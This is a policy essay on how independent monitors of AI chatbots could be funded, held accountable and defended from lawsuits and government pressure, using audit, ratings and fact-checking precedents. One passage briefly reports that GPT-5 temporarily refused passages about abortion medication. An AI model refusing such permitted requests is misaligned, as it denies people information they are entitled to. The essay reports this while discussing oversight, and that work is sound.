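Confidential auditors could look much further inside the companies. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information and an examination of the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything significant.

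A company could protect its secrets by showing its most sensitive files to a few auditors on its own premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or by having an AI system summarise files that are too sensitive to share. Both methods suit an auditor, whose full report goes to the company's board, but not a public monitor, which could learn why a chatbot's answers changed and then be unable to tell anyone. Most public monitors would do better to decline such access and stay free to publish.

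Monitors can do a great deal without inside access. The broadcasters found Gemini's poor sourcing, and IFPG found Claude's wrong registration deadlines, by asking the chatbots questions and checking the answers. Outsiders can also check whether a company's public claims match what its chatbot does, and they can compare competing products, which an auditor hired by one company usually can't. They cannot reliably establish why an answer changed, how many people saw it, or what the company knew.

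Monitors could pass these questions to auditors. Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents and major changes to trigger a new review, and a monitor's report of a sudden change could also trigger one. GPT-5 briefly refused passages about abortion medication, and Dai and colleagues could show when the refusals began and ended. An auditor with access to OpenAI's change log could have checked what the company altered that week and published a one-line answer without revealing the system prompt.

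## Who should pay for a monitor, check it and defend it?

A monitor that turns down confidential access stays free to publish, but it still needs money, and its funder may care about the results. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports that these auditors found 7 percent of factories above the legal limit for airborne particles, while independent technicians who repeated the measurements found 59 percent.

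The researchers changed the arrangement for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had technicians recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and these plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can say how much the payment method contributed on its own.

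### What each source of money does

| Source of money | Example | Likely pressure on the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from rated companies | Film and game ratings | Keep the industry willing to submit its products |
| Subscriptions and licences | NewsGuard | Produce findings that customers will pay for |
| Public money | ODIHR's election missions | Avoid angering the governments that set the budget |
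| Donations | Full Fact | Follow donors' interests, which can change |
| The monitor's own media business | The EBU and BBC study | Find fault with a competitor |

Fees are less dangerous when the company that pays them can't switch to another rater. A studio that dislikes an R from CARA can't get a PG-13 from a rival board, but companies that issue bonds can choose among credit rating agencies. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as a third agency, Fitch, gained customers, the two established ones gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. Chatbot companies don't have to hire a monitor, so a monitor funded by their fees would be under even more pressure to please them. A compulsory levy would remove most of that pressure, because the companies would have to pay regardless of what the monitor found.

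NewsGuard takes no fees from the news sites it rates. Consumers and advertisers use its ratings, according to Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026). It also sells AI companies data on false claims, so it regularly publishes evidence of a problem and sells a remedy for it. This gives NewsGuard a reason to prefer questions that produce alarming percentages, though it doesn't make the evidence wrong.

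Broadcasters have a different conflict of interest. In June 2025, while the broadcasters' study was under way, the BBC threatened to sue Perplexity over its use of BBC journalism. The BBC's interest is more likely to have affected which criteria the study used than the facts it reported. Publishers care strongly about whether chatbots link to their pages, and sourcing was the criterion that put Gemini last. But anyone can check a publisher's claim that a link is missing.

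Donors can have a stake in the industry too. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who funds many AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A monitor that accepted his money would have to explain why people should trust its results for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

### When AI companies are the partners

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films, apps and AI products for families, announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024. The two planned to write guidelines and teaching materials, and to pick family-friendly versions of ChatGPT for OpenAI's store. In 2025 Common Sense rated ChatGPT a "moderate" risk and Google's Gemini a "high" one. In January 2026 Common Sense merged its proposed California ballot measure on children and AI with a rival measure from OpenAI.

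ChatGPT may have deserved the better rating. Common Sense has also criticised its partner OpenAI, warning in November 2025 that ChatGPT and three competitors were unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. But a parent who learns of the partnership has no simple way to tell whether it affected the rating. The easiest way to check would be for someone with no tie to OpenAI to regrade the same conversations.

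In 2025 the charity Full Fact said that Google had ended its support, which had been worth more than £1 million in the previous year. Full Fact now tests Google's chatbot, Gemini, and a sceptic could suspect it of resentment, just as they could have suspected it of leniency while the grants lasted. Either way, a monitor is in a weak position if one company it tests can force it to dismiss staff by withdrawing funding.

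### Checking the people who count viewers

An outside body has checked US television ratings for more than sixty years. In 1963 a committee of the US House of Representatives held hearings on the firms that measured audiences and exposed careless methods behind the figures broadcasters used to decide which programmes to keep. To avoid regulation, the industry set up what is now the Media Rating Council. Measurement companies that want its accreditation disclose their methods and pay for audits by outside accountants. The council's members, who include broadcasters, advertisers and advertising agencies, then vote on whether to accredit them.

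During the pandemic, Nielsen stopped sending technicians into the homes whose viewing it measured. Networks suspected that faulty equipment was making their audiences look smaller. The council's review found that in February 2021 Nielsen had probably understated television use by adults under 50 by about 2 to 6 percent. Nielsen asked the council to pause its accreditation while it made repairs. In September the council refused and suspended accreditation of Nielsen's national ratings.

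Networks and advertisers mostly kept using Nielsen's figures because so many contracts depended on them, though several networks began trying competitors. The council restored accreditation in April 2023, after Nielsen repaired its panel. In January 2025 the council accredited a newer Nielsen service that adds data from millions of set-top boxes and smart televisions. The suspension was embarrassing for Nielsen and probably useful, but it did not put the company out of business.

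The council works partly because networks gain when a measurement company counts too many viewers, while advertisers gain when it counts too few. A council of AI companies would lack that balance, since all of them would like fewer reported faults. A council that checks chatbot monitors would need members who suffer when a monitor is too lenient, such as schools and patients' groups, as well as the companies that suffer when it is too harsh.

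### Checking the fact-checkers

Fact-checkers have had a common code since 2016. The International Fact-Checking Network, based at the Poynter Institute in Florida, asks members to commit to fairness, to openness about their sources, funding and methods, and to honest corrections. An outside assessor, often a journalist or academic who knows the country, examines each applicant's published work. The network's board then decides whether to accept the applicant, and the network publishes the assessment.

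An assessor can easily check whether a group applies the same standard to all parties or hides its donors. Checking whether the group's verdicts are right is much harder, especially on half-truths like those PolitiFact and the Washington Post disagreed about.

The code became commercially important when Facebook, now Meta, hired fact-checkers and accepted only those that had signed it. For many of them, losing the network's approval would have meant losing their largest customer. But passing outside assessments didn't protect them from losing Meta's business. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would drop the programme in the United States, saying that fact-checkers had been too politically biased.

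### Who would accredit AI auditors?

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed people who audit algorithms. Only 1 percent of the auditors thought existing regulation was sufficient. The paper recommends compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings so that others can review them, and a role for the people a system is most likely to harm. It also recommends a formal way of evaluating auditors, and possibly accrediting them.

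Brundage and colleagues have a more detailed plan for audits with inside access. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a sympathetic auditor. A non-profit would oversee the auditors under government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation.

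Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so an honest audit could have put a large consulting business at risk. Listed companies must now pay a fee to fund the board, which inspects their auditors, but they still choose and pay those auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to that arrangement "urgently explored".

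Several contributors to the plan work for groups that already assess AI companies and would gain from a larger market for audits. An accreditation scheme can also favour established firms if small groups can't afford it. Requiring public monitors to have a licence would be a mistake, because a fact-checking charity shouldn't need permission to ask ChatGPT about voter ID and publish the answer. Voluntary accreditation would be safer, with an outside team regrading a random sample of the monitor's answers each year. If the team regraded 200 answers and disagreed with 10, readers would know the disagreement rate was about 5 percent, give or take 3 points.

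### X's lawsuits

Elon Musk's social network X has sued two groups that monitor it, with very different results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, had reported that hateful posts were widespread on X. X accused it of using software to collect posts. When CCDH opened an account in 2019, it accepted terms that banned such "scraping" but did not define it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

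In March 2024 the judge, Charles Breyer, dismissed the case. He ruled that CCDH's reports were protected by California's law against suits meant to suppress speech, and wrote that X "wishes to have it both ways" (Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*). X sought damages for harm to its reputation without having to prove that the reports were false. The digital rights group EFF explains that the contract and computer-hacking claims failed because X hadn't shown the kind of loss those claims require. X appealed, arguing that its case was about scraping, not the reports (MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*).

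The dismissal is encouraging for chatbot monitors, many of which would have to break similar terms to automate questions in a chat interface. But X has since added a clause to its terms that charges $15,000 for every million posts someone views in a day beyond its limit. An AI company could set a similar fee for automated questions, which would make it harder for a monitor to argue that there was no loss.

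The other suit concerns a November 2023 report by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, that showed ads for large brands next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Several advertisers then left the platform. X claims that Media Matters used an account that followed only extremists and big brands, and reloaded the page until the combinations appeared. X says almost nobody else saw them.

Both sides could be right about the facts. Media Matters showed that the pairings could happen, and X argues that they were extremely rare. If the report had stated how many pages its staff loaded and how many contained a bad pairing, readers could have judged how rare the pairings were. Chatbot monitors risk the same dispute when they publish a shocking answer without saying how many attempts it took to get it.

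X filed this case in a federal court in Texas, where the state's law against suits meant to suppress speech doesn't apply, so Media Matters had no quick way to end it. In April 2026 the judge ordered Media Matters to give X employee lists and information about its editorial process (*Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (Brewer, 2026)). In July the judge ordered X to hand over formerly public posts that X had deleted, but not those that users had removed themselves (*Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026)). Nearly three years after X sued, the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

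X has also sued in Ireland and Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that in December 2025 an appeals court lifted a Californian court's block on those suits because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it. Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars on the dispute, and it laid off staff in 2024. *X Corp's lawsuit and Texas's investigation into Media Matters for America*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that the purpose of the suit is to impose such costs. A small monitor could run out of money defending itself even if it won every ruling.

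### The Federal Trade Commission

In May 2025 the FTC ordered Media Matters to hand over internal messages, budgets and any evidence that it had coordinated with other advocacy groups. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspected an illegal advertising boycott. Media Matters alleged that the order was retaliation for its reporting on X (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

A district judge blocked the order in August, calling the matter "a straightforward First Amendment violation". According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), two of three appeals judges kept the block in place in October, noting that the FTC had not said which law Media Matters might have broken. Courts had already blocked investigations by the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri (ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026)).

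The FTC withdrew its demand in April 2026, and the case ended on 4 May. Media Matters (2026) called the outcome "a complete and total victory" because the FTC had confirmed that the group was not a target and promised never to send it a substantially similar demand. Other monitors shouldn't expect the same outcome because, as the conservative Americans for Prosperity Foundation points out, it is "almost unheard of" for a court to stop such a demand before the agency tries to enforce it.

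The FTC sent NewsGuard a demand in the same month, covering its ratings, methods and communications since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before it sued in February 2026. The FTC dropped this demand in April too, but the judge refused NewsGuard an injunction because it hadn't shown irreparable harm (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*). NewsGuard appealed, and argued in June that the FTC was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden (MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026)). In October the appeals judges asked its lawyer what the harm was (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

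The harm NewsGuard describes comes mainly through its customers. When the advertising companies Omnicom and IPG merged in 2025, the FTC attached conditions that NewsGuard says effectively stop Omnicom from using its ratings. *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), published by Techdirt, which strongly supports NewsGuard, connects the FTC's action to a complaint by the conservative broadcaster Newsmax about its own rating. UPI reported that WPP, Publicis and Dentsu accepted similar terms in April 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. Havas followed, and the FTC announced that all six of the largest agencies are now under such orders.

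These orders bar an agency from directing an advertiser's money based on views about a site's accuracy or journalistic standards unless the advertiser explicitly asks. An advertiser can still request NewsGuard's ratings. But NewsGuard had relied on a few agencies to reach many advertisers, so the government could cut off much of its market without banning the ratings.

### Do ratings suppress lawful speech?

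The FTC makes the critics' case in economic terms. It alleges that from 2018 the ad agencies agreed on a common "Brand Safety Floor", and that sites below it risked losing all advertising. NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rates websites, then allegedly used the label "misinformation" to take money away from publishers with disfavoured political views. If every agency applies the same list, a publisher with lawful but unpopular opinions can't find a buyer with different standards, and may lose its income without a hearing. Ferguson has also said that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to large left-leaning outlets.

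NewsGuard replies that its criteria are public and apolitical, that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it, and that its ratings are opinions customers may ignore. It argues that the government is the one deciding what people may hear.

The critics have a reasonable point about concentration, because a rating has a different effect when six agencies adopt it jointly than when one reader consults it. But the agencies would be to blame for any agreement among them, and it would be just as objectionable if the ratings were perfect. The evidence for an illegal boycott is also thin. The agencies settled, so no court tested the FTC's allegations at trial. In March 2026 a Texas judge dismissed X's own suit against advertisers for failing to state an antitrust claim (*Judge Tosses X Corp. Suit Alleging Advertisers Engaged In Illegal Group Boycott* (Mealey's, 2026)), and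 X later dropped its claims against the World Federation of Advertisers (Law360's *X, Ad Group End Fight Over Alleged Ad Boycott Scheme*).

Chatbot monitors could face a similar complaint if schools or employers used their findings to decide which chatbot to buy. They can reduce the risk by publishing separate results instead of a pass mark, and by staying out of any joint decision among buyers. They should also make their reports free and public, which would make it much harder to describe the reports as commerce. The FTC argued that the Global Disinformation Index was engaged in commerce and not journalism because it licensed its list privately to paying clients.

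### Visas

Monitors outside the United States can also face pressure from the US government. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Ahmed, who is British but a permanent US resident, sued, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

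The State Department objected to campaigning for restrictions on speech, which a monitor that only checks registration deadlines does not do. A hostile official might still be hard to persuade of that if the monitor also lobbied for chatbot regulation. An international monitor should avoid depending on one person who has to travel, and should keep copies of its records in more than one country.

### Three possible forms

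| | Independent charity | Universities and broadcasters | Public body at arm's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Free of government and media owners, but dependent on donors | Hard for one partner to control, but broadcasters compete with chatbots | Free of the companies, but exposed to politicians |
| Money | Grants that usually last a few years | Partners' staff time and research grants | A budget or levy, stable until the politics change |
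| Expertise | Has to hire most of it | Strong in statistics, languages and news | Can build it up, but may struggle to match industry pay |
| Legal exposure | One lawsuit could exhaust it | Partners have lawyers, who may be cautious | Can have protection in law, but companies can challenge its decisions |

A charity could afford the testing more easily than the lawsuits. If it collects 1,090 answers a month from each of four chatbots and a person needs 15 minutes to grade each one, the grading takes 1,090 hours a month, or about seven full-time graders. If an automated grader did most of the grading and people checked a tenth of the answers, one person would be enough. Metaxa and Engler warn that the cost rises with the number of topics, languages and countries. Even so, Media Matters' legal bills probably exceed the cost of years of such work. A charity therefore needs insurance and a legal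 reserve from the start, and should already have lawyers who have agreed to defend it.

A consortium is better at monitoring. The broadcasters' study could use journalists in 18 countries, and universities could have supplied the agreement scores it lacked. In England, peer-reviewed articles in academic journals also have special protection against libel claims. But large institutions have other interests to protect. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied false rumours about elections, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional investigation cost the university millions of dollars. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the centre.

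A public body could have the right to demand data and could be funded by a levy. But governments have their own opinions about chatbots. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of "ideological neutrality". A public monitor that graded political balance would constantly be suspected of enforcing such a standard. Keeping the monitor at arm's length from government helps only while politicians respect the arrangement. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 partly to keep politicians away from programmes. In 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion of the corporation's funding, and in January 2026 the corporation's board voted to dissolve it.

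The charity seems best suited to publish the results, with universities and broadcasters doing much of the testing under contract. The charity would own the data and take legal responsibility, so a nervous partner could leave without ending the project. A public body would better suit a narrower job, such as checking whether chatbots give the correct rules on voting, tax and benefits. Countries with well-protected public institutions could reasonably give that body a larger role.

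### Rules to adopt before the first test

The charity should take no money, free credits or paid work from any company it tests, and should buy its subscriptions at the normal price. No donor should provide more than a fifth of its budget, so that it could survive losing one by making cuts. Staff shouldn't directly own shares in AI companies, and anyone who has worked for one should wait a year before grading its chatbot. Some broadcasters will have licensing deals or lawsuits with AI companies. The charity should list these next to the results and give the affected answers to graders from another organisation.

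The monitor should keep a public log of corrections, with the reason for each change. If an error alters the order of two chatbots, it should correct the web page and also send the correction to everyone who received the original report, because newspapers will already have quoted the old ranking.

Companies will have had a chance to reply before publication, but they also need a way to appeal afterwards. Two or three people who had no part in the grading should decide each appeal within 30 days and publish their reasons. CARA allows appeals only against strict ratings, but a chatbot monitor should let users and rival companies challenge a pass as easily as the chatbot's maker can challenge a failure. The disputed result should stay online, marked as under appeal, because taking it down would give companies a reason to appeal against every result.

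Finally, the charity should announce its publication dates in advance and give no company, donor or partner a veto. Donors should see the results when the public does. Each report should include the questions, the complete answers, the type of account and the number of attempts, except for questions that must stay secret until the charity retires them. Before seeing any answers, the staff should also write down why they chose each question. If a company sues, its lawyers may read the staff's messages, and this dated record would be the best reply to an accusation that the charity went looking for embarrassing results.
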